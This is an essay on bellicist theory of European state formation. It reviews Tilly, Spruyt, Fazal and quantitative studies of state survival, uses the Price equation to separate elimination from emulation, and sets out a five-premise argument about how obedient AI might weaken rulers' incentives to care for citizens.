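# Military competition as selection among states, from early modern Europe to rivalry with advanced AI

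## The claim that war made states

Bellicist theory is the view that war, and preparation for it, is the main cause of the growth of the modern state. It comes from historical sociology, and most of its evidence is European. Around the year 1000, Europe had more than 1,000 independent political units, including feudal monarchies, city-states, federal empires and territories ruled by churchmen. By the twentieth century about 30 remained, according to Stuurman (1995), in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, and most were national states with a central administration, regular taxes and a permanent army. Bellicist writers attribute both the fall in numbers and the similarity of the survivors mainly to military competition.

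The best-known version of the claim comes from *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1982), by the American sociologist Charles Tilly. Tilly compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a threat and then charge for reducing it. Kings taxed their subjects to pay for defence against dangers that the kings themselves had often provoked. He thought this comparison fit European rulers much better than three more flattering accounts of government: that it rests on a social contract, that rulers sell a service to willing buyers, or that a society's shared norms produce the government that suits it.

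If war rewarded rulers who built up their power and punished those who did not, governments with advanced AI could face the same pressure. They might have less reason than earlier rulers had to look after the people they govern.

"State" has a technical meaning in this literature. In the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined it as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. Weber defined the state by force because force is a means specific to it, and its aims cannot define it. Tilly's definition is nearly the same, but it drops the word "legitimate" and makes success a matter of degree. He describes states as fairly centralized organizations whose officials "more or less successfully" claim control of the main means of violence in a large territory. On this view, a king differs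 from a bandit chief in scale and in how many other power-holders back his decisions.

Extraction means a government taking money, goods and people from its society through taxes, loans and conscription. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions across its territory. Most of Tilly's account is about how each increases the other.

Later in the lecture, in a passage reprinted by the American foundation FEE, Weber describes the making of the modern state as an expropriation, in which the state took the means of rule from nobles and other privileged office-holders who had controlled them in their own right. Weber's contemporary, the historian Otto Hintze, attributed the way states are organized to war and conquest. Hintze held that states began as military organizations, with hardly any line between the army and the government, according to the encyclopedia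 article *Otto Hintze*, which summarises both claims. Like Hintze, Tilly explained a state's institutions at home by its rivals abroad, but gave money a much larger role.

### From one war to the next

Tilly's sequence begins with a great lord who fights well enough to dominate a substantial territory. In this account, lords fought to check or overcome their competitors and to enjoy power inside a secure or growing territory. They did not set out to build states, and Tilly insists that they did not ordinarily foresee that states would result.

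War takes men, arms, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them. A ruler could raise money quickly by conquest, by selling property or by seizing capital from those who had it, but these sources run out. Rulers who meant to go on fighting needed regular taxes and lenders who would lend again. Subjects had not always tolerated such taxes. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off the royal estates and to levy taxes only for war.

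In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to carry on the war against the emperor Charles V. The royal debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. These totals are hard to compare because French governments went bankrupt and tampered with the currency along the way. Tilly also reports that the debt of 1715 equalled about eighteen years of royal revenue, which is easier to interpret.

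Extraction required people to assess and collect taxes, keep accounts and deal with those who refused to pay, so it left behind tax agencies, exchequers, courts and police forces. It also brought rulers into conflict with local magnates. Kings could not fight wars without lords who brought their own armed followers, but these lords were also their most likely rivals. The Tudors broke up the lords' private bands and demolished their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, began a similar disarmament in the 1620s, but the royal monopoly of force took another half-century to become effective.

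Wars left behind more administration when they were harder to pay for. Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of larger neighbours from a small population, and the effort produced an immense bureaucracy that reached into much of German social life. England taxed a rich, commercial economy with a fairly small fiscal apparatus. Holland levied high taxes with an even smaller one, and Denmark could collect customs from ships at the entrance to the Baltic. The size of a government is therefore a poor measure of its capacity, since a large tax office may only mean that taxes were hard to collect.

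Rulers also had to bargain for the means of war. The people who held men, supplies and money were, in Tilly's words, "reluctant to surrender them without strong pressure or compensation" (quoted in Duck of Minerva, 2013, a blog on international relations). Members of favoured classes lent money, supplied technical services or helped to control the rest of the population, and in return the ruler helped them against their own enemies. Ordinary people had less to offer and often resisted. Where they resisted vigorously, Tilly argues, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do.

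A ruler who survived a war was better prepared to fight the next one. Taxes and spending jumped in wartime and seldom fell back to their old level afterwards, a pattern that the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman named the "displacement effect". British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. When the next war began, the ruler already had tax collectors in place, creditors who expected to lend again and fewer armed rivals at home. Historians call a state organised around regular taxes and long-term war loans a fiscal-military state.

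Tilly builds on a model by Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice, in which a prince needs 50 million pounds to hold off enemies and keep subjects in order but collects 75 million. Lane called the surplus of 25 million tribute. The arithmetic doesn't determine how the prince spends it, and a prince who spends it on palaces gains no military advantage over his neighbours. The cycle of war and state-building continues only if a good part of the surplus goes back into soldiers, ships and tax collectors.

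Tilly acknowledged that his essay presented the whole account with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". The sequence is an idealization. The French and British figures show war, debt and taxation rising together, as one would expect if Tilly were right, but figures from a few countries cannot establish how general the pattern was or what else raised taxes. Later scholars used statistical tests to address those questions.

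### Three paths to the national state

For centuries Venice, Muscovy and France fought wars and remained very different places. If war drove every ruler through the same cycle, Europe's states should have looked alike much sooner than they did. Tilly's later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), explains the differences by arguing that a ruler's methods depended on what there was to extract and who held it. In the book, "coercion" means the use of administration and violence to control people in a territory, and "capital" means markets, transport and credit.

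On the coercion-intensive path, of which Russia is the standard case, rulers governed large farming regions with few towns and little money in circulation. Peasants, most of them serfs, got little from the state and gave up part of their harvest only when forced. Rulers generally left the forced collection to landlords and other intermediaries, who passed on a share.

Rulers on the capital-intensive path, which Venice followed, dealt with merchants. Trade is easy to tax where it passes through a marketplace, and a city full of merchants can lend to its government. But many cities were strong enough to resist a prince or set the terms of their obedience. Large territorial states formed slowly or not at all in the most urban parts of Europe.

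England and France took a path between the two, which Tilly calls capitalized coercion. Their rulers brought cities and capital inside a territorial state and put them to productive use, whereas a purely coercive monarchy would have just extracted what it could from them. Stuurman explains that this combination won because coercion-intensive monarchies had authority and people but too little capital, while city-states had capital and efficient government but too few people. States could manage with either weakness while wars were small and rulers could hire soldiers by the season, but once war required large standing armies, they needed both people and capital. Which states had both depended largely on geography. Tilly found that the big national states grew up mainly at the edges of Europe's central belt of towns, "where cities and capital were accessible but not overwhelming".

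Stuurman admires this scheme and finds its explanation of the map of early modern Europe largely convincing, but accepts only a weak form of it. In Stuurman's view, the demands of war and the local balance of coercion and capital are necessary but not sufficient to explain why Europe's states differed as they did.

### What the slogan runs together

Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war." People who repeat this may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

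- *War builds capacity inside a state.* This is a claim about one government over time, and the way to check it is to compare what that government could tax and enforce before its wars and after them.
- *War eliminates weak states.* Here the subject is the whole population of states. What matters is which ones disappeared, and whether weakness was the reason.
- *War forces rulers to grant rights in exchange for resources.* This concerns the relation between a ruler and the ruled, and the evidence lies in the history of charters, assemblies and courts.

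Any one of these claims could be true and the others false. If war never raised any government's revenue, but conquerors regularly absorbed the poorest governments, the average state would grow richer even though no single state had improved. Capacity would rise everywhere if every state survived every war and taxed more heavily after each one. War could also make a state stronger and its subjects less free, if the ruler built a powerful army by suppressing the local assembly.

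Conflating the claims has also produced bad objections. Critics often reduce Tilly's argument to "more war, more state" and then cite a war that ruined some government. Duck of Minerva treats this as a misreading, at least of the 1990 book, where Tilly describes one European trajectory, not a general law. In his account, whether a given war strengthened the central government depended on social classes, military technology and relations with other states. Wars that wrecked particular governments are compatible with that account, and if a neighbour then absorbed the ruined state, they are examples of elimination. It would count against Tilly if war had, on balance, weakened central governments across Europe in those centuries.

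The claim about rights is the most contested of the three. Stuurman rejects it as an account of where parliaments came from, partly because medieval assemblies predate the military changes that supposedly produced them. It is also the only one of the three claims in which ordinary people gain something from their rulers' wars, so it matters a good deal whether it is right.

### The argument in five premises

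The claims about capacity and elimination say nothing about how a state treats its citizens. Join them to an assumption about the cost of welfare, and they yield an argument about what kind of state lasts:

1. States compete by force, and the winners eliminate or subordinate the losers.
2. Winning depends on the resources that a state extracts and reinvests in power.
3. Surplus welfare reduces those resources.
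4. So states that seek power come to prevail, by elimination or by emulation.
5. Obedient AI leaves premises 1 to 4 in place and removes the reasons that made welfare useful to power.

Tilly writes that before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, which is close to the first premise. He adds that during the twentieth century it became common for states to give, lend or sell each other the means of war, and clients of the United States and the Soviet Union could survive while neglecting their own war making. Security supplied in this way by an ally or patron is called protection, and it lowers what a state must spend on its own defence. The first premise includes the word "subordinate" because a defeated state may keep its flag and its seat at conferences while somebody else decides its policy.

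The second premise includes the word "reinvests" because wealth does not help a state win a contest of force unless it becomes military or economic strength, as Lane's prince and the 25 million pounds illustrate.

The third premise, which is not part of Tilly's mechanism, applies only to surplus welfare, meaning spending on citizens beyond what adds to the state's power. Comfortable pensions for people who will never work or fight again would be a clear example, unless they buy loyalty that the state needs. Instrumental welfare is spending on citizens that also makes the state stronger, such as schooling that trains technicians or health care that keeps potential recruits fit. Most real programmes combine the two, so the premise covers only part of what they spend.

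The fourth premise covers two routes to the same result, elimination and emulation. In selection by elimination, the mix of states changes because some kinds are destroyed or absorbed more often than others. In emulation, states survive and copy the rivals they fear or admire. The political scientist George Modelski, whom Tilly quotes, gives the example of Peter the Great, who rebuilt Russia on Dutch models. Citizens could lose by either route. If a government cuts pensions to match a neighbour's army, it changes as surely as if the neighbour had conquered it, though far fewer people die.

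The fifth premise concerns obedient AI, which is AI that does whatever its principal intends. The state principal is the person or body in a government whose instructions the government's AI systems follow. The premise draws on Tilly's account of bargaining, in which rulers had to offer their subjects something because the subjects held the men, money and skills that rulers needed and could withhold them. If obedient machines did the fighting, the work and the administration, a ruler would need much less from subjects and so have less reason to offer them anything, while rival states would be as dangerous as before.

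Premises 1 to 4 are about history, so the record of European and other states can support or undermine them. Premise 5 is a forecast. No government has yet been able to do without its citizens in this way, so the past provides only indirect evidence, from what rulers needed their citizens for and how they behaved when they needed them less.

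## What it means for selection to act on states, and whether it does

Natural selection requires three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), the differences persist from one generation to the next (inheritance), and members with some traits survive or reproduce more often than members with others (differential survival). The biologist Richard Lewontin put the conditions in roughly this form in 1970, and they don't refer to genes or even to living things. Military competition can change what kinds of state exist if states meet these conditions, but otherwise even frequent and terrible wars might not favour any kind of state over another.

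States plainly vary. Europe in 1490 had kingdoms, city-states, prince-bishoprics and free cities, with very different armies and taxes.

Inheritance is a harder case, because states do not have offspring. But a state resembles its own past, since tax offices, armies and laws outlast the people who run them. This persistence is enough for a trait to become more common when states without it disappear. A conqueror can also impose its institutions on the land it takes, which is closer to reproduction. Early modern conquerors did this badly. Until the French Revolution, nearly all large states were composites whose provinces kept much autonomy, so a king who won a province often left it quite unlike the rest of the kingdom.

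Selection requires differential survival, meaning that states with a particular trait die more often than states without it. If states died often, but for reasons unrelated to how they taxed or armed, the mix of states would change without direction, which biologists call drift. Most of the dispute about selection among states is about whether their survival depends on their traits in this way.

### Separating elimination from emulation

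Elimination and emulation can both be at work in the same century. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into a part that comes from unequal survival and a part that comes from change in the survivors:

change in the average trait = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a state's value of the trait, w is its chance of surviving the period, and w̄ is the average of those chances. Δz is how much the trait changes in a state that survives. Cov(w,z) is positive when states with more of the trait survive more often, and E is the average over all the states that existed at the start. The covariance term measures elimination. The other term measures emulation, provided that only copying changes the survivors.

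Take an invented world of 100 states. Fifty spend 2 percent of output on arms and fifty spend 10 percent, so the average is 6 percent. Over a century, 60 percent of the low spenders survive and 80 percent of the high spenders do, which leaves 30 low spenders and 40 high ones. No government has changed its policy, but the average among the 70 survivors is now about 6.57 percent. Elimination has raised it by about 0.57 points. (In the equation, the covariance is 0.4 and average survival is 0.7, and 0.4 divided by 0.7 is about 0.57.)

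Now suppose that fear leads each of the 30 surviving low spenders to raise its arms budget by 2 percentage points. That adds 60 points in total, or about 0.86 when averaged over the 70 survivors, and brings the average to about 7.43 percent. Emulation has raised the average more than elimination did, even though three in ten states died during the century.

Elimination without copying is slow. If the same odds held for five centuries and no new states formed, about 20 of the 100 states would be left, and four of them would still be low spenders. The effect of elimination also depends heavily on the death rate. If the survival rates were 90 and 95 percent instead of 60 and 80, elimination would add only about 0.11 points in a century, while the same 2 points of copying would add about 0.97. So if states rarely die, military pressure has to work mainly through what governments copy.

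The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population whatever the causes at work. A positive covariance would not prove that arms saved the high spenders, since they might have been rich enough to buy allies as well. In a real case, the emulation term would also include the effects of revolutions, bad harvests and new kings, which all change the budgets of surviving states. Data on arms budgets are mostly unavailable for the hundreds of small states of early modern Europe, so researchers have tested for selection using territory, which they can measure from maps.

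### Counting states and weighing them

Between the mid-fifteenth and the late eighteenth century, siege guns, new fortifications and larger armies made war much more expensive, a change that historians call the military revolution. If bellicist theory is right, small states should have disappeared during this period. Abramson (2016) tested this in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, using the boundaries of every European state from 1100 to 1790. A political unit counted as a state if it could tax, was not occupied by a foreign power, and did not share its ruler with another unit. This definition includes some very small places. Lübeck enters the data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect its own taxes and tolls. The county of Nassau enters in 1160, becomes two states when two brothers divide it in 1255, and four when one half splits into three after a death in 1303.

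The average size of a European state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as a bellicist would expect. But a few very large states account for that increase. Europe had also acquired many tiny states, and the median size fell from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to only about 290 in 1790.

Abramson then estimated how a state's size affected its risk of disappearing through conquest or merger, and found that larger states were more likely to disappear. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth. This relationship did not detectably change during the military revolution. Abramson argues that where trade revived and towns grew, small states had the money to hire soldiers and buy guns, and so could stay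 independent.

Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues (2023) found much more support for Tilly, using largely the same border data. They matched the borders to a list of 346 wars between states, and counted a territorial gain as war-related only if the gainer and the loser had just fought on opposite sides. The number of states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a net drop of only 18 percent. But the concentration of territory, measured as the chance that two places picked at random in Europe belong to the same state, rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

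War was closely tied to the increase. Large states gained land slowly in peacetime and much faster in wartime, and states that had gained land in earlier wars tended to gain more in later ones. The results held when the researchers removed Russia and Prussia, two of the most warlike states. Like Abramson, they found that large states disappeared more often overall. But in wartime small states died far more often than large ones, while in peacetime large states were more likely to die, often through dynastic unions.

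The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Abramson studies the typical state and counts each state once, so a hundred small principalities outweigh France. Cederman and colleagues weight states by territory. When Prussia took Silesia from the Habsburgs in the 1740s, the Silesians got a new government but no state died, so a count of state deaths would miss the change. Abramson's tests also include no data on wars, so they can't distinguish a duchy that a cousin inherited from one that fell to a siege. And they begin in 1100, almost four centuries before Tilly thought war began to consolidate European states.

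Weighting states by land is the better guide for the people living under these governments, since it comes closer to measuring what kind of state a person was likely to live in. By that measure, selection did act on states in early modern Europe, more through the growth of winners than through the extinction of losers. The Price equation can include both effects if w is the factor by which a state's territory grows, with w equal to zero for a state that dies.

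The evidence doesn't establish which trait the winners had. Neither data set records how much of its revenue a state spent on arms or anything else, and a state can be large without being especially militarised. Causation also runs both ways, because large states started more wars. Cederman and colleagues partly address this by comparing the same pair of states in war and in peace, but nobody can observe how the Thirty Years' War would have gone if Sweden had been smaller.

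Their longer series, which draws on a different atlas, shows that Europe's consolidation before 1914 did not last. Concentration stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century and peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War. It was 0.26 during the Cold War and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, leaving Europe about as fragmented as it was in the early seventeenth century. Nationalism is a likely reason for the decline, since it gave subject peoples a claim to their own states.

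### Which states died after 1816

State death is the loss of a state's independence through conquest, occupation, merger or break-up. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who has done the best-known work on state death since 1816, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that, by this test, one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in those years. Fazal's earlier book, *State Death*, reports that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

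Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest backed by American power. North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 is one of the few clear exceptions. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq also count as violent state deaths under Fazal's definition, though they did not change either country's borders.

For well over a century states died often enough for selection to work, but their deaths seem to have depended more on location than on power. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), a statistical analysis of which states died and when, finds that the states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals, and that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it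 alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting both China and Russia.

This is a problem for the argument that military competition rewards extraction. If a state's survival depends on its location, and location is unrelated to how much the state extracts, then the covariance between extraction and survival in the Price equation is close to zero, however many states die.

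Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) found much the same in a larger population, which included "territorial contenders" as well as recognised states. Territorial contenders are organisations that control land and people without diplomatic recognition. Gleditsch, in a short notice of the book, gives Somaliland as an example. In Lemke's data, strength was unrelated to state death, and states that won their conflicts did not last longer. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's *When States Die* (2012) had examined territory as another route to state death. In a chapter of *How States Die*, "Political Geography and the Survival of States", Lemke tested whether territorial disagreements could explain both why a state is a buffer and why it dies, and found no support for the idea. Buffer states were still more likely to die. They also lost more of their wars, which partly explained their deaths, so military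 performance matters at least for states in bad locations.

Power may still help states survive. Strong states may get into more dangerous wars than weak ones, and weak states may look for allies because they are weak. Either tendency would hide a real benefit of strength in the statistics. But a bellicist who claims that the weak were weeded out after 1816 has to explain why two separate data sets show so little sign of it.

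States can also come back after they die. According to Fazal, about half of those that died violently after 1816 were later resurrected, and nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor. A review in the Asian Review of Books of *Before Colonization*, Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths's survey of non-Western states, lists Fiji, Korea and Cambodia among the many that died and reappeared, usually when colonial rule ended. Resurrection has no equivalent in biology, and it could in principle restore a kind of state that conquest had removed. In practice, it may restore a people and a name more than a form of government. For example, the two Koreas of 1948 had little in common with the monarchy that Japan annexed in 1910.

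### Do states learn what wins wars?

Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains how states behave by the distribution of power among them, thought that states die remarkably rarely. Waltz was ready to bet that the United States, the Soviet Union and perhaps even Uganda would still be around in a hundred years, when Ford and IBM might not be. (The Soviet Union lasted another twelve.)

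Waltz's theory doesn't require many states to die. Competition leads states to imitate the military methods of the most successful power, because those that fall behind expect to suffer for it. Waltz also described socialisation, by which members of a group come to behave alike because the others reward conformity and penalise deviance. A government that saw Poland's three neighbours partition it could learn from that without being partitioned itself. This is a good answer to the objection that states rarely die, but it makes the theory depend almost entirely on emulation, and so on whether governments can tell why the successful states won.

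In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman argues that states die too seldom for elimination to remove bad practices, and that learning from war is much harder than theorists assume. Major wars are infrequent, and the armies that fight them differ in dozens of ways, so a general staff can easily copy irrelevant features of the winning army, such as its uniforms, along with those that mattered. The adoption of citizen armies in Europe illustrates the difficulty. France experimented with one first, Prussia's version became the most widely copied military organisation of the nineteenth century, and Britain adopted one last. But small professional armies that freely hired foreigners had also won wars, so a war ministry could not have determined which kind of army was better just by looking at who had won.

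In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) also disputes the usual account of European empires, in which centuries of fighting at home produced armies that nobody elsewhere could resist. He points out that the forces Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined the military revolution. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. If so, Europe's overseas empires are poor evidence that competition had made Europeans better at war than others.

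For weapons, by contrast, there is good evidence that societies copy one another. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) records which of 46 military technologies were present in 373 societies across 35 regions, over almost 10,000 years. The level of military technology in a region rose with world population, closeness to the trade routes linking the two ends of Eurasia, and the arrival of iron and cavalry. A society's own population, territory and administrative sophistication made little difference. This is roughly what one would expect if weapons spread by contact and fear, since rulers within reach of mounted archers had a strong reason to acquire horses, whatever their form of government.

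A tax system is harder to copy than a crossbow because it is not an object that a foreign envoy can take home. Turchin and colleagues also measured change from century to century, an interval long enough for states to copy the wrong thing before the right one. Their findings support the view that states copy each other's weapons, but do not establish whether they copy each other's budgets or social policies.

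Sharman's objection is less comforting for citizens than it might seem, because a government may still cut pensions if it wrongly believes that paying for them would make it lose the next war.

### Mergers by marriage and copying out of admiration

Large states can form without conquest or military emulation. The sociologists Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma argue that dynastic politics did more than war to reduce the number of states in Latin Christendom. In their account, kings mainly wanted to extend the family line and gained territory as a by-product. The important change was primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, which stopped families from dividing their lands in every generation as the counts of Nassau had done. Royal marriages then joined the undivided inheritances. Gorski and Sharma count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610.

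If they are right, much of Europe's consolidation was closer to drift than to selection, since a kingdom could disappear because its king had only daughters, however strong it was. Some of the territorial record fits this account. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war between 1490 and 1790, and much of the Habsburgs' early growth came from well-chosen marriages. But Prussia grew mainly by war, and so did the Habsburgs in the southeast, where they took land from the Ottomans, with whom they had no marriage ties.

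Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages were terms of a peace treaty, and that conquest may have indirectly reduced the number of dynasties. Their method probably understates the role of force, because it codes a province that a weak state surrendered under threat as a peaceful transfer. Their reply seems fair for the sixteenth century onwards. It is weaker for the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when much of the dynastic consolidation took place, because their main analysis does not cover them.

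East Asia offers a case of emulation under little military pressure. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argue that Korea and Japan built centralised states between about 400 and 800 by learning from China, and that military competition does not explain why they did so. Japan's Taihō code of 701, for instance, set up ministries and a legal system modelled on those of Tang China. In Huang and Kang's view, rulers borrowed these institutions for the prestige of Chinese civilisation and for an advantage over rivals at home, and were not in a constant struggle for survival against their neighbours.

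East Asia also had periods in which war eliminated many states. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* finds close similarities between Europe's wars and those of China's Warring States period (471–221 BC) and of Japan from 1467 to 1603. All three periods began when a large empire collapsed into hundreds of smaller units. In China, one state, Qin, eventually conquered all the others, an outcome that the balance of power prevented in Europe. Huang and Kang study a period centuries away from both East Asian periods, so both accounts can be correct.

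Why governments copy each other matters for the fourth premise, that power-seeking states come to prevail. Governments that copy out of fear will tend to copy whatever they think wins wars, but those that copy out of admiration may adopt a legal code, a religion or a school system. The spread of these is no evidence that states are converging on military strength.

### What the Darwinian vocabulary is good for

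Even if selection acts on states, historians would not necessarily have reason to borrow the methods of biology. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg grants for the sake of argument that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation, and asks what a social scientist gains by knowing this. The most promising gain would be what Bagg calls the adaptationist heuristic, which is to ask what a trait is for. It works well in biology because a few pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators, account for much of what animals do, and because biologists can accept drift, or random change, as the explanation when they find no function.

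Human societies face far more pressures, and researchers usually can't run experiments to separate them. When a Darwinian explanation does succeed, it tends to repeat what historians already knew. Describing Prussia's bureaucracy as an adaptation to dangerous neighbours, for example, restates an old explanation in newer words. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a survival analysis of premodern societies, gives some idea of how many pressures there are. Conquest was one proximate cause of a state's end, along with coups, earthquakes and droughts. The risk of ending rose over a state's first 200 years and then levelled off. Rivals alone would not obviously produce that pattern, and the paper suggests that something may gradually undermine a state's resilience.

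Bagg's point is an objection to any loose claim that history selects for ruthless states. It has less force against a claim that names one pressure and one trait, because evidence could show such a claim to be false. For example, military competition would not have selected against welfare, even in a very warlike period, if states that spent heavily on their citizens died no more often than others, lost no more land, and faced no pressure to cut that spending when a rival armed.

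## City-states, leagues, empires and territorial states as competitors

The territorial data do not show whether Europe's winners shared a form of organisation. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional Selection in International Relations* that they did. According to Spruyt, the main forms of rule in late medieval Europe differed in who held final authority within them and in whether that authority stopped at a fixed border.

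| Form | Final authority inside it | Fixed borders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire | An emperor, at least in principle | No, since the emperor claims to rule all Christendom | Holy Roman Empire |
| City-league | Nobody, since each town decides for itself | No | Hanseatic League |
| City-state | Shared between a dominant city and its subject towns | Yes | Venice |
| Sovereign territorial state | A king, or a king with a parliament | Yes | France, England |

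"Sovereign" here means that the ruler has the last word at home and recognises no higher authority abroad.

### Three answers to feudal disorder

Long-distance trade revived from the late eleventh century, but feudal rule suited it badly. France had perhaps 300 mints, and its northern half had about 300 codes of customary law. England had as many as 25,000 local variants of its weights and measures. Merchants might have to settle disputes by combat. Townspeople wanted reliable money and written law, and rulers wanted a share of the profits from trade.

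By the early fourteenth century, neither emperor nor pope had united Europe. Kings in France and England, self-governing cities in Italy and leagues of towns in Germany all offered merchants something better than feudal lords did, and all could raise more resources than the lords. Territorial states therefore had to outlast two other successful forms of rule, and some of these rivals were richer. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions took in about 60 percent more revenue than France.

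Spruyt thinks that territorial states prevailed partly because kings could standardise. The French crown, for example, had cut the number of mints to about 30 by the early fourteenth century. Kings could also keep agreements, because they could plausibly bind their subjects to them. During the Hundred Years War, the king of France claimed that he alone could negotiate with the English. Territorial states were also compatible with one another, because two kings who accepted a border agreed where each one's authority ended. A league that recruited towns inside a kingdom, however, was a standing threat to the king. Once these advantages were clear, towns went over to territorial rulers, and elites elsewhere copied the territorial state.

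Spruyt accepts that territorial states became better at war, but objects that bellicist accounts rarely explain why. Size alone does not explain it, since England held its own against France with only 40 percent of France's population. Spruyt argues that a unified economy and obedient towns let a king get more out of the resources he had. His theory is closer to Tilly's than it first appears, because war could still have eliminated the territorial state's rivals.

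The French evidence is mixed. Kings issued edicts on weights and measures in 1540, 1557, 1575 and 1579, but they probably repeated them because the earlier ones had not worked.

### How four rivals ended

The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, was an association of trading towns that dominated commerce in northern Europe. Its towns held their first general assembly in 1356 and their last in 1669. Spruyt puts its membership at 160 to 200 towns, whereas *Competition and Institutions*, a conference paper on the Dutch takeover of the Baltic trade, describes over seventy in the fourteenth century. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of members so that they would know which ships could claim the League's privileges, but the League refused.

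The Hanseatic League waged war on Denmark, England, Holland and Sweden, but it could not make its members pay their share or honor the agreements it made. Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England in 1437, yet the League still demanded that they receive the treaty's benefits. Its towns never agreed on a common currency. Members relied on family ties to know whom to trust, and a merchant who formed a partnership with an outsider could lose two fingers as punishment.

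The Hanseatic League ended without a military defeat. Territorial princes absorbed some of its towns, while others left for a prince's protection or became independent states. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the League but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as individual cities. Spruyt takes this as evidence that the League's form counted against it, since these cities were no more powerful alone. But Amsterdam had become the centre of the Baltic grain trade by the end of the fifteenth century, so the League had been declining for about 150 years by 1648. Spruyt concedes that the princes could hardly have excluded it in its prime. The League ended mainly because its towns left or were absorbed, and the loss of recognition made recovery less likely.

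The Italian city-states had borders and could make binding treaties, and they lasted longer. About a dozen had taken over the 200 to 300 independent communes of northern Italy, often by force, and they governed their subject towns almost as colonies. Venice obstructed some industries on the mainland it ruled to protect those in the city, and its subjects called it "the city of three thousand tyrants". When a foreign army approached, subject towns often preferred the foreigners to the city that ruled them. Most city-states did not standardise weights and measures until the eighteenth century, when some of their rulers took Prussia and Russia as models.

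The Venetian republic, which by tradition elected its first doge in 697, fell to Napoleon Bonaparte's army in 1797, and France then handed the city to Austria. After Napoleon's defeat, whether a fallen state was restored depended partly on recognition by the victors. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, they restored many of the princes he had deposed, but left Venice to Austria and gave Genoa to the king of Sardinia.

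The Dutch Republic is an awkward case for Spruyt's theory. Its provinces renounced the king of Spain in 1581 and formed a federation with no formal sovereign, yet it was a leading power of the seventeenth century with about as many people as Venice. Spruyt replies that Amsterdam supplied much of the revenue and effectively ran the country, and that the lack of a central government hurt the Dutch in the long run. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the theory, because if one rich city can substitute for a sovereign, formal hierarchy matters less than whether somebody can get the members to pay. French troops and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew the Republic in 1795, and three years later its successor adopted a unitary constitution modelled on the French one. Conquest and emulation therefore both contributed to the change.

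The Holy Roman Empire lasted from 962 to 1806, but according to Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, it was no more than a loose federation of German principalities by the thirteenth century. Its rulers gave up their claim to govern all Christendom in stages, including the settlements of 1555 and 1648, according to Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*. Hundreds of tiny members survived inside the empire. Spruyt argues that larger states accepted them as legitimate because they had borders too, and so did not threaten the principle of territorial rule.

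That acceptance ended when French military supremacy made it possible for the Holy Roman Empire's own members to break it up. In 1803 a settlement made under French pressure abolished nearly all the church principalities and all but six of the free cities, and larger German states absorbed their land. Sixteen princes left the Empire in July 1806 to join a confederation under Napoleon's protection, and the emperor gave up the crown in August.

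The Dutch Republic, Venice and the Holy Roman Empire all fell to France within twelve years. Spruyt dates the defeat of city-states and leagues to about 1650. This fits the Hansa, but it is almost a century and a half too early for Venice, and the Dutch Republic was near its height in 1650. Several forms of organisation coexisted for most of this period. Spruyt accepts this in his 2007 chapter, noting that harsh selection for a single type is rare even in biology.

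### The Warring States and the victory of Qin

In ancient China, competition continued until one state was left. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656–221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries, the Chinese system behaved much like the European one. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others, and each failed because a coalition formed against it, it overreached or it broke apart.

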